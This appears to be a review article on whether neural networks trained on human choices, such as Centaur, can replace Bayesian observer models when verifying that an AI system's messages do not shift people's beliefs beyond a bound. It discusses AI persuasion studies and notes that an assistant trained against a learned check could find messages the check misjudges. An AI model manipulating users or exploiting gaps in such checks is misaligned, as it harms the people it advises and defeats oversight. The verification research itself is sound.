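# Learned neural predictors of human judgment as alternatives to Bayesian observer models

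## Why a proof that an AI does not manipulate people needs a model of people

A learned predictor of human judgment is a neural network trained on records of human behaviour to output the probability of each response a person might give in a described situation. A Bayesian observer model does a similar job with an equation that represents a person as having prior probabilities and revising them by Bayes' rule in light of evidence. Economists and psychologists built much of their theory of belief on Bayesian observers. Neural networks became serious alternatives only when datasets with many thousands of human choices appeared.

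The choice between learned neural predictors and Bayesian observer models matters in AI safety because some researchers want to prove that an AI system will not manipulate the people who talk to it. Verification here means showing that a system meets its specification, either by proof or by a statistical bound with stated assumptions. Researchers must therefore first specify what counts as manipulation, which is hard to do.

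### Limiting the effect of a message

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four ingredients: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. People are often wrong about how a system influences them, so asking them is a poor test of covertness. A system can also have an incentive that it never acts on. The system's effect on the person is easier to specify than its incentives, intent or covertness.

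An effect-based specification limits what an AI's messages do to people's beliefs or choices, whatever the messages say. Let x stand for the context (the conversation so far and the person's situation), M(x) for the set of messages the system may send in that context, and h(x, m) for the probability the person gives to some claim after reading message m. Write h(x, ∅) for the probability the same person would give with no message. The specification is then:

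for every context x and every message m in M(x), |h(x, m) − h(x, ∅)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest shift the rule allows. The difference inside the bars is the message's treatment effect, which is the response with the message minus the response without it.

Wording is a poor guide to a message's effect on people, which weakens any rule about wording, even though such a rule would be simpler because a checker could apply it to the text alone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by truthfully mentioning some recent crashes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model, which had instructions to push one side, or read static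 cards that leaned one way, and afterwards gave their final view. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it changed people's minds, so a filter that removed such cues would put no firm limit on belief change.

Effect-based rules also have gaps. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which a manipulative attempt causes by bypassing a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. The inequality covers only outcome harm. It also restricts beneficial influence. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a tutoring system that picks maths exercises exists to change what students believe. A ban on all influence would make it useless. Whoever writes the specification must therefore use value judgments, which no proof can supply, to decide which claims it covers, how large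 ε may be, and what counts as "no message".

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This rule depends partly on effects but covers only those techniques, whereas the inequality above constrains the effect regardless of technique.

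### The person as part of the environment

The function h returns a number for each context and message, and nobody can evaluate the inequality without it.

In formal verification, a model of people belongs in the model of the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the verification task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M, running in environment E, satisfies property P. If M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system, but if M gives advice, E has to include a model of the person who receives it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes this point about semi-autonomous cars, where the human driver is part of the environment, and adds that verification would need guarantees on how accurately models of such drivers predict their behavior.

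*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls the description of the environment a world model. It argues that without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and not what effects those outputs have. Those effects include people's beliefs. Any guarantee is therefore conditional on the world model. If people respond as h describes, no message moves them by more than ε. If they respond in some other way, the theorem is still true but is no evidence about them.

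If we assume nothing about people and let h range over every conceivable way of responding, only a silent system would pass, because some conceivable person jumps from 0 to 1 on reading "good morning". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes a milder version of this problem, in which environment models that include too much behaviour produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

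Measurement does not remove the need for a model of people either. Akbulut and colleagues used ten thousand people to estimate the effects of one AI model in three domains, and the results differed between domains and between countries. The specification covers every message the system might send, most of which nobody has read yet. Extending the measurements to those untested messages requires a model of people.

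### Bayes' rule and an insurance plan

The traditional candidate for h is the Bayesian observer. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim "this insurance plan suits me". An assistant then writes that customers with similar medical bills usually save money on the plan. The weight of this message as evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of receiving it if the plan suits the person, divided by the probability of receiving it if the plan does not. Let the ratio be 3. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

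posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, which correspond to a probability of 1.29/2.29, or 0.56. The treatment effect is 0.26.

Real people might average 0.45, a treatment effect of 0.15. With ε set at 0.20, that effect meets the specification, but the Bayesian observer's larger effect does not.

The 0.45 is illustrative, but its direction is realistic. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people even odds on a question with two possible answers, then showed them signals of 16 different strengths. Participants moved too little on strong signals and too far on weak ones. The switch came at signals that are right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so people would be expected to under-react to a ratio of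 3. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average participant responded as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. On that curve, a ratio of 3 counts as about 2.6, and the insurance customer ends at 0.52. That number is tentative because the curve comes from an abstract laboratory task, although Augenblick and colleagues found the same broad pattern in sports betting and stock-index options.

For strong evidence, the Bayesian observer overstates a message's effect on people, so a proof that relies on it is conservative. For weak evidence, it understates the effect. A message with a likelihood ratio of 1.22 raises the Bayesian observer's belief from 0.30 to 0.343, but the fitted curve puts a person's belief at 0.357. If each message may shift belief by at most 0.05, a verifier that uses the Bayesian observer will approve this message, even though it shifts a person's belief by 0.057.

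### Fitting a function to records of people

A learned predictor replaces h in the specification with a fitted function f. Researchers collect contexts, messages and people's responses, then adjust the network's weights until f assigns high probability to the recorded responses. After training on enough records of insurance advice, f would output about 0.45 for the example above because that is what people do, but it would not explain why they do it.

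The usual score for such a predictor is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln f(yᵢ | xᵢ, mᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the response given in case i, and N is the number of responses. Scores are in nats, and lower is better. Assigning equal probability to two options scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the predictor assigned to people's actual responses was e^(−0.44), or 0.64. Language models output text in pieces called tokens, and a response may contain several. *Centaur* (2024) sums the logarithms within each response and then averages across responses, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) also sums over the tokens of each answer.

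A large network can memorize its training records, so a good score on those records is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data, which are responses kept out of training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a foundation model of cognition, meaning one learned predictor for many kinds of experiment. They trained it on 90% of the participants in a large collection of psychological experiments and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur scored 0.44 on the held-out participants. Hand-built theories, which use equations written by researchers and have few free parameters, scored 0.56, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.57. The held-out participants had taken the same experiments as the training participants, so these scores measure only how well the models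 predict new people in familiar situations.

Small differences in this score can correspond to errors large enough to matter for a specification. Suppose 100 people read the insurance message, and 45 of them answer yes when asked whether the plan suits them. A predictor that outputs 0.45 for everyone scores 0.688. If nothing on record distinguishes these people, no predictor can do better, because people in the same position answer differently. Researchers call this best possible score the noise ceiling. The Bayesian observer outputs 0.56 and scores 0.712. Its error of eleven percentage points is more than half of an ε of 0.20, but it worsens the score by only 0.024 nats.

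### The argument for replacing the Bayesian observer

The argument looks short: learned predictors forecast people better, so proofs about manipulation should use them. Written out, it takes five premises.

1. Learned predictors are more accurate than Bayesian observers and other hand-built theories. If they are not, there is no reason to switch.
2. Researchers know enough about how the predictors reach their answers. A network could arrive at 0.45 through some quirk of the questionnaire that has nothing to do with insurance.
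3. The predictors predict the quantity that the specification names, which is the change a message makes to a belief. Forecasting which plan people will pick is a different task.
4. Their accuracy holds where the AI will be used. The people in the training records may be paid survey-takers, and the customers may be elderly, ill or in a hurry.
5. Their accuracy survives an AI that optimizes against them. If a developer trains an assistant to sell plans and uses f as the check, training will favour messages for which f outputs 0.45 and people go to 0.80.

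Some of these points have also been made outside AI safety. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) tell engineers that a usable theory of human decisions must be accurate and generalize to new contexts. In their account, theories of rational choice generalize easily but are false, while neural networks predict better given enough data but often have trouble outside the domain of their training. If this account is right, it gives good grounds for premise 1 and reason to worry about premise 4.

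Premise 2 matters because tests cover only a sample of messages, and understanding how f works is one of the few grounds for trusting it on the rest. It is still the easiest premise to dispute as a requirement, since nobody would need to know how f works if tests covered every message. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. If they are right, gaining evidence for premise 1 may make premise 2 harder to satisfy.

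Even if all five premises hold, what anyone can prove remains an open question. A theorem about the network f applies to people only if the verifier can bound the network's error. If f is never wrong by more than δ, with or without the message, then proving that the message shifts f's prediction by at most ε − 2δ also proves that it shifts people's judgment by at most ε, as the specification requires. If ε is 0.20 and δ is 0.05, the verifier has to prove that the prediction shifts by at most 0.10. Negative log-likelihood does not supply δ, because it is an average over the tested responses and δ is a limit on the largest error.

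Engineers who switch from Bayesian models to learned neural predictors also give up explicit assumptions and, usually, a small number of parameters. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes a listener of limited ability with just three parameters: how many layers of reasoning about the speaker it can manage, how faithful its prior is, and how well it approximates likelihoods. Because the assumptions are explicit, a critic can replace one and see how the results change. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, with a model of how observers judge what a character in a puzzle game believes. Its output correlated 0.92 with people's ratings under one prior and 0.86 under another. The high correlation does not show that the Bayesian observer is a good model of persuasion,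 because judging someone else's beliefs is different from changing one's own.

Stated assumptions also make theorems possible. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that knows the facts and wants a person, who must guess them, to answer "yes" as often as possible. Their main theorem limits how much the person can gain from the AI's messages, not how much the person's beliefs can change, but one step of the proof applies directly to the insurance case. Suppose the plan suits 30% of customers, and a customer buys only when the probability that it suits them is at least one half. At least half of the buyers must then be people it suits, so no policy of messages can make more than 60% of customers buy. The cap depends on customers knowing how the assistant chooses its messages and updating by Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve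 Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes from the theory of non-Bayesian persuasion that the sender's best strategy depends on how the receiver updates, so no single model of updating yields strategies that work best on every receiver.

Bayes' rule is also a standard of good reasoning. If 0.30 was a sensible starting belief, the message warrants a belief of 0.56, whatever customers actually come to believe. But a network trained on people who overreact will output their overreaction as the expected response.

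## Predictive accuracy: neural networks against hand-built theories in single domains

The argument for replacing Bayesian observer models rests first on the premise that learned predictors forecast people's responses better than hand-built theories do. Researchers have mostly tested this on one kind of task at a time, by comparing scores on held-out responses. Networks usually predict better than the theories when data are plentiful and worse when data are scarce. But most of the theories they beat were not Bayesian observer models, and most of the tasks had people make choices rather than revise their beliefs.

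### Completeness: how much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

A raw score is hard to read on its own, because people are partly unpredictable. An accuracy of 55% would be very good for the direction of a share price and very bad for the movement of a planet. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to motivate a measure they call completeness, which is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a theory delivers:

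completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average error on held-out data. E_naive is the error of a simple rule, and E_best is the error at the noise ceiling. Completeness is 0 when a theory predicts no better than the simple rule and 1 when it explains everything predictable in the data.

Their first example uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout and has a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, has an error of 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people can also distort the probabilities, has an error of 67.38. To estimate the noise ceiling, Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts the average answer in the training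 data for each lottery, which has an error of 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, while expected utility reaches 11%. Prospect theory's error is close to the lowest anyone can achieve without knowing more about the individual student.

A lookup table works only when many people answer each of a small number of questions. For larger and more varied datasets, researchers often use a trained network's score to estimate the noise ceiling, as Oh and Gobet (2026) recommend in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* for networks trained on psychological experiments. This is a convenient way to judge theories, but it can't be used to evaluate the network, because the network's completeness is then 100% by definition. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that an algorithm used this way may fall short of the best achievable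 score by an unknown amount.

Completeness also depends on how the questions were chosen. One theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where each game had one action that did much better than the rest against a random opponent.

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) takes each theory's parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them. On the Zurich lotteries that involve gains, prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike outcomes below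 what they expected, keeps 3%. A verifier is in a similar position with every new message because there are no responses to that message to fit.

### Choices between gambles

Most of the comparisons concern risky choice. A person chooses between two gambles, each a list of payoffs and probabilities. The model predicts the share of people who pick the first gamble, and its score is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed shares.

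Neural networks did badly at first. The 2015 Choice Prediction Competition supplied only 90 problems for training (Ho and Griffiths). *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard neural network that received only the payoffs and probabilities had an error of 0.0739 on the competition's test problems, compared with 0.0099 for a hand-built theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools).

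In BEAST, a person values a gamble by adding its expected value to the average of a few imagined outcomes, plus random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) puts the calibrated number at three. The person imagines some of these outcomes according to the stated probabilities. For others, they treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether the payoff is a gain or a loss, or assume the worst. The theory uses the same handful of parameters for everyone.

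Bourgin and colleagues transferred the knowledge in BEAST, a hand-built theory, to a neural network. They generated about 100,000 new gamble problems and used BEAST, instead of human participants, to produce a choice share for each. They trained the network to imitate these predictions, then continued training it on the small set of human choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned. They call the result a cognitive model prior. Its error on the 2015 problems was 0.0053, against 0.0070 for the best earlier method. On the 2018 competition's data, its error was 0.0048, against 0.0057 for the winner.

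They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, to measure how the value of theory changes with the amount of data. It holds 242,879 judgments on 13,006 gamble problems, with about 16 participants per problem, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. With 1% of the training problems, or about 100, a network that started from random weights had an error of 0.039, while one first trained to imitate BEAST had an error of 0.016. With 25% of the problems, the advantage shrank to 0.0009. With all of them, about 10,000, the errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945, so imitating BEAST first made almost no difference.

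When Bourgin and colleagues drew random samples of 210 problems from the dataset, matching the size of the 2018 training set, BEAST's error varied widely from one sample to the next. Small differences between entrants in the earlier competitions are therefore weak evidence about which one predicts people better.

Peterson and colleagues (2021) published the best-known analysis of this large body of choices in *Science*. Ho and Griffiths explain the method, which treats each theory as a restriction on a network. Under expected utility, the value of a gamble is

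V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ its probability and u a function for how much people value money. Economists usually pick a formula for u. Peterson and colleagues put a neural network in its place and trained it on the choices, which finds a good utility function without anyone having to guess its shape. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with π(pᵢ), a distorted probability, and π can be learned in the same way. Lifting the restrictions altogether leaves a network that takes in both gambles at once and outputs a choice probability.

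With the full dataset, this unrestricted network predicted better than every existing theory. Oh and Gobet put the number of theories at 21 and add that the network captured how the value people place on a gamble depends on the problem it appears in, which none of the theories had formalised. With little data, the unrestricted network did worse than the theories. Peterson and colleagues also built a model that mixes the classic theories. It matched the unrestricted network's accuracy and predicted well with far less data. The classic theories evidently contained most of the right ingredients but lacked a rule for when each one applies.

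### Theory as an input to machine learning

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition, which directly tested combinations of theory and machine learning. Entrants could train on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 others, whose results the organisers withheld until the deadline. Twenty teams submitted models.

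The winning entry was a learned model, though not a neural network. It used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Theory supplied two kinds of input features. Insights, as Plonsky and colleagues call them, are single behavioural tendencies turned into numbers, such as which gamble has the better worst outcome. A foresight is a theory's complete prediction, in this case the choice share that BEAST computes for the problem. The trees learn from the data when to keep BEAST's prediction and when to adjust it. Removing either kind of feature made the predictions worse.

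Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is how many people one would have to watch on a given problem before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7, so it predicted about as well as a panel of two dozen people would have. A model based on BEAST without any machine learning came second with 22.7, and the one entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth with 15.2. The organisers found that 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. The gap between using theory and not using it was significant.

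The quality of the theory also mattered. In a follow-up on problems without feedback, BEAST alone had an error of 0.0100, which fell to 0.0092 when its predictions were used as a feature in a machine-learning model. The same change lowered the error of the best version of prospect theory from 0.0198 to 0.0190.

Theory became nearly redundant for Bourgin and colleagues once data were plentiful, but Plonsky and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the winning hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning models on large datasets as well. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, recommends anchoring predictions in theory even when data are plentiful and even where the theory alone predicts poorly. The two findings may be compatible, because Bourgin and colleagues used theory only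 to set a network's starting weights, which further training can overwrite, whereas BEAST-GB receives the theory's prediction as an input for every forecast.

### Games, planning and exploration

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for games in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two actions and a table gives the payoffs. They recorded 93,460 decisions from 4,900 participants, who each played 20 games. Participants got no feedback between games, so the data show how people approach a game they have not seen before.

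Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best reply to the other's, was 24% complete. A behavioural theory did much better, at 82%. It assumes that people dislike risk, think only one step ahead about their opponent, and choose noisily:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU is the expected utility of an action, and a larger η means less noise. If A's expected utility is 2 units higher, the theory predicts that people choose A 73% of the time when η is 0.5 and 60% of the time when η is 0.2. The theory uses a single η for all games. When Zhu and colleagues used a network to set the theory's parameters separately for each game, completeness rose to 97%. In this study, 100% completeness is the score of an unrestricted network, so these percentages measure only how closely each theory approaches that network. The journal version, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic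 decision making* (2025), also reports that the network predicts people more accurately than leading theories.

The largest comparison by far concerns planning. For *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) obtained 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million users of a mobile app that offers 4-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on 90% of the games, until larger networks no longer predicted better. The largest scored 1.87 nats per move on held-out games and picked the exact square 42% of the time. The hand-built theory of lookahead, which its designers had already refined over several experiments, rates positions by counting useful patterns, searches along the most promising line of play, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It scored 0.30 nats worse, which means the network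 assigned typical human moves a probability about 1.35 times as high. A revised version of the theory, built after studying where the network did better, reduced the gap by 0.03 nats. Comparison with the network showed that a theory can miss a good deal of what is predictable even after years of expert work.

*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) studies exploration, meaning when people try the less familiar of two options. Here too, neural networks predicted choices better than the standard model. Seven network designs scored between 0.43 and 0.48 nats per choice, where lower is better, and the standard model scored 0.54. That model is a logistic regression with a few free parameters, a weaker baseline than the one in the previous comparison.

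### Few of the beaten theories were Bayesian observers

Expected utility, prospect theory, BEAST, Nash equilibrium and the lookahead theory all describe how people choose, and none includes a prior that is updated with evidence. Expected utility is the closest to a Bayesian observer model, because the textbook Bayesian updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility. But most of the gamble problems state the probabilities. Expected utility's errors on those problems come from how people weigh payoffs and stated probabilities, so they aren't evidence about how people revise beliefs.

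Few studies have run head-to-head tests on belief updating. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed four experiments with 382 people in total. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two cages and judged which cage it was. In one design, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are of a certain type, and the experimenter draws six balls. If four of the six are of that type, the likelihood ratio is 1.4 in favour of cage A, which gives cage A a probability of 0.58 if the cages were equally likely at the start. Across these experiments, Bayes' rule was the best single model of people's choices, although many individuals deviated from it.

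Mu and colleagues then fitted a model with four parameters: a general bias towards one cage, a weight on the evidence, a weight on the prior, and the amount of noise. Bayes' rule is the special case with no bias or noise and both weights equal to one. Deeper networks, with far more parameters, did not predict people substantially better. This result only modestly favours simple models, because the design had just 21 distinct situations (three priors, each with seven possible counts in a draw of six), and a smooth curve with four parameters leaves little for a deeper network to improve on. Mu and colleagues also note that their model can be described as a two-layer neural network, so the distinction between the two approaches is slight in this task.

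The most informative comparison is in concept learning, where people infer a rule from examples. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) compares well-known Bayesian models of such tasks with networks trained in three ways: on human answers only, on synthetic answers from the Bayesian model only, or on the synthetic answers first and then the human ones. The third method follows Bourgin and colleagues but replaces BEAST with a Bayesian observer. The table gives the total negative log-likelihood on held-out human responses, so lower is better.

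| Model | Number rules | Logical rules | Simple categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 31,333 | 79,023 | 5,554 |
| Network trained on people only | 31,465 | 106,926 | 5,925 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model only | 31,436 | 77,250 | 5,601 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people | 28,158 | 69,424 | 5,261 |

The network trained only on human data predicted people's judgments less accurately than the Bayesian model in all three tasks. This fits the pattern from risky choice, since there was little human data (178 sets of numbers in the first task). The network that started as a copy of the Bayesian model was more accurate than the Bayesian model in all three tasks.

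An example from the first task shows the effect of the extra training. A hidden program has produced the numbers 66 and 78, and people judge which other numbers up to 100 it might produce. The Bayesian model gives a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and only 0.05 to "even numbers", because the range contains 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, which makes the two examples almost ten times as likely under the narrower rule ((50/16)²). Most people don't notice that both numbers are multiples of 6 and see only that they are even. The network trained on both sources gives "even numbers" a probability of about 0.46.

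Lake and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian model to the same human data to see whether it could match the networks. Giving each of its 5,084 hypotheses its own prior probability did not help. Fitting the likelihoods as well lowered the score to 28,737, which closes about four fifths of the gap to the best network. Most of the error on this task therefore came from the model's assumption about how examples arise from a rule. This version still averages over hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires, but with more than 500,000 parameters it loses most of the simplicity that made the original attractive.

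The ranking also depends on the measure. In the number task, the network trained only on human data did worse than the Bayesian model on negative log-likelihood and on correlation with human answers, but its typical error in predicting the share of people who say yes was smaller (0.22 versus 0.30). A specification that limits shifts in probability is more closely tied to this error than to the other two measures.

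Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, count Bayesian models among the standard hand-built models of behaviour. They observe that ideal observers, which make the best possible use of the information they have, often fit people only after researchers add limits such as noisy senses or poor memory. They also call the methods then used to compare networks with human behaviour impoverished. Few studies of perception or physical reasoning have scored a Bayesian observer and a trained network on the same large set of held-out human responses. The claim that learned predictors beat Bayesian observers therefore rests on a handful of tasks, and in those tasks the winning network had first learned from a Bayesian observer.

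### From average error to a limit on every message

A model can have low completeness and still make small errors, so completeness can mislead anyone who needs a limit on error. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Two quasi-Bayesian models, which assume people reason from a mistaken view of chance, were only 10% and 14% complete. But invented flips are nearly unpredictable, so there was little for any model to predict. The better model's mean squared error was 0.2492, and the lookup table's was 0.2441. The difference of 0.0051 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 in the predicted probability. If the error were about that size for every sequence, a verifier could tolerate it despite the model's low completeness.

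But a lower average error does not imply a lower δ, the limit on the predictor's largest error. Suppose a theory is wrong by 0.10 on each of 1,000 messages, and a network is wrong by 0.01 on 999 of them and by 0.60 on the last. The theory's mean squared error is 0.01 and the network's is 0.00046, about 22 times lower, so the network would win every contest described above. With ε at 0.30, the theory leaves a usable margin of ε − 2δ = 0.10, while the network leaves no margin because its δ is 0.60.

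This does not favour hand-built theories in general. No contest has established how large the errors of BEAST or any Bayesian observer can get, and the case of 66 and 78 shows that a Bayesian model can make a large error on a particular input.

A network's average error limits how common large errors can be, provided that new messages come from the same source as the tested ones. If the mean squared error is s², the share of cases with an error above δ is at most s²/δ². The best network on choices13k, the largest dataset of its kind, has a mean squared error of 0.0091. If the error on messages were the same, at most 23% of them could have an error above 0.20. For errors above 0.05, the formula gives 3.6, which sets no limit because a share can't exceed 1. Part of the 0.0091 is sampling noise, since each observed share comes from about 16 people, but even if nine tenths of it were noise, up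 to 36% of messages could still have an error above 0.05. For the formula to guarantee that fewer than one message in a thousand has an error above 0.05, the mean squared error would have to be 0.0000025, about 3,600 times lower than the network's.

A similar calculation works for scores in nats. When a response has two options, the mean squared error in the predicted probability is at most half the distance to the noise ceiling. In the insurance example, the Bayesian observer scored 0.024 nats above the ceiling, so its typical error could be at most 0.11, which was its actual error. The calculation needs an independent estimate of the ceiling. When the only estimate is the network's own score, as in the studies of games and planning, the distance is zero by construction, so the calculation cannot limit the network's error.

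## Models trained on many experiments at once

Each network in those comparisons learned a single kind of task. A network trained on 4-in-a-row cannot produce a prediction for a gamble or for a sentence about insurance. An assistant can bring up almost any subject, so a verifier who wants to replace h with a learned predictor needs one that accepts ordinary text and covers many kinds of situation. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which began as an ordinary language model.

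### From experiment records to a predictor

Binz and colleagues collected experiments with public records of every response. They rewrote each experiment by hand as text, with one transcript per participant containing the instructions, whatever the participant saw, each response and any feedback. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They included only experiments that text could convey without much loss, so the dataset underrepresents tasks that depend on pictures or sounds.

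The collection is less varied than one would expect from 160 experiments. In the preprint, *Centaur*, 79 of them share one design, in which people try out two lotteries as often as they like before choosing between them. These 79 experiments supply about a tenth of the choices.

The starting point for the predictor was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues froze all of them and added small trainable matrices, known as low-rank adapters, to the model's linear layers. If X is the input to a layer and W its frozen weights, the layer now computes

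Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets how strongly the added term counts. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ only 8 rows, which is what a rank of 8 means. For a layer that turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others, W has about 67 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapters add 0.15% to the number of parameters, and training changes nothing else.

Training normally penalizes a language model for every token it predicts badly. Binz and colleagues penalized only bad predictions of the human responses, so training did not reward the model for predicting the experimenters' instructions. They went through the data once because longer training led to overfitting. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

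One transcript tells a participant that lottery W pays 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. It continues:

"Lottery H offers 3.0 points with 100.0% probability. You press H."

In the data file, double angle brackets around the last H mark it as a human response. Centaur processes everything up to the opening brackets and outputs a probability for each possible next token, including W and H. If H gets an illustrative probability of 0.70, this response adds −ln 0.70, or 0.36 nats, to the score. If the participant had pressed W, with a probability of 0.30, the response would have added 1.20 nats. Centaur's average on gambles of this type is 0.53 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.59 for the option the person chose. Centaur predicts the key press but gives no reason for the choice and no estimate of what the person believes.

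### Scores on held-out participants

Centaur averaged 0.44 nats over 992,867 responses from held-out participants, against 0.56 for the hand-built models. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, within 0.02 nats of models that psychologists had designed for these tasks, even though Meta built it to predict text in general. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted better than the hand-built model in all but one experiment, but the table in the preprint shows two exceptions. One is a grammar task, where the hand-built model was a lookup table of how often people give each answer at each point in the session. The other is the horizon task, a game with two slot machines, where the hand-built model scored 0.36 and Centaur 0.40.

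These averages give every response the same weight, so the largest experiments dominate them. The preprint's table groups the data into 40 tasks, 32 of which have a hand-built model for comparison. If each of the 32 counts equally, the averages are 0.52 for Centaur, 0.66 for Llama and 0.73 for the hand-built models. Llama beats the hand-built model in 24 of the 32 tasks with no training on the experiments, which is a reason to examine how strong the hand-built models were.

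Binz and colleagues fitted each model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts traditional models at a disadvantage, since researchers usually fit them to each person separately. A language model can adapt to a person without refitting, because the transcript contains that person's earlier responses. After ten safe choices, Centaur can raise the probability of an eleventh, whereas prospect theory with shared parameters gives the same forecast for a cautious person and a reckless one. Prospect theory was also the comparison model for choices13k and for the problems from the 2018 competition, even though BEAST had about half of prospect theory's error in the follow-up to that competition.

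A noise-ceiling analysis shows how much Centaur's predictions depend on a person's earlier responses. On two tasks, choices13k and a choice between smaller sooner and larger later payments, Centaur scored well above the estimated ceiling. The estimate assumes that a person's responses are independent of one another, so a model that uses earlier responses can exceed it. When Binz and colleagues prompted Centaur to predict each response without the earlier ones, it did only about as well as the hand-built models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

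A customer using an insurance chat assistant for the first time has no earlier responses on record. If the result carries over, Centaur would predict this customer's first reaction about as well as a simple theory would. The evidence covers only two tasks, and Centaur was trained on full sessions rather than isolated questions.

### One Bayesian rival among fourteen

Binz and colleagues used 14 hand-built models. Only one of them, GP-UCB, starts from a prior and revises it by Bayes' rule. It applies to games in which people search for high rewards among related options, for example 30 options in a row where neighbours pay similar amounts. The model holds a prior over smooth reward curves and updates it after each reward. It then chooses option i with probability

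P(i) ∝ exp(β(mᵢ + e^γ sᵢ))

where mᵢ is the reward it expects from the option, sᵢ is its uncertainty about that reward, and β and γ are the free parameters. Another of the 14 has the name "rational model", but it has no prior. It takes the correct answer in each trial as given and fits how often people press each key.

The table shows scores from the preprint for tasks that bear on the comparison, in nats per response. Lower is better.

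| Task | Hand-built rival | Centaur | Llama | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles with stated odds | Prospect theory | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| choices13k | Prospect theory | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
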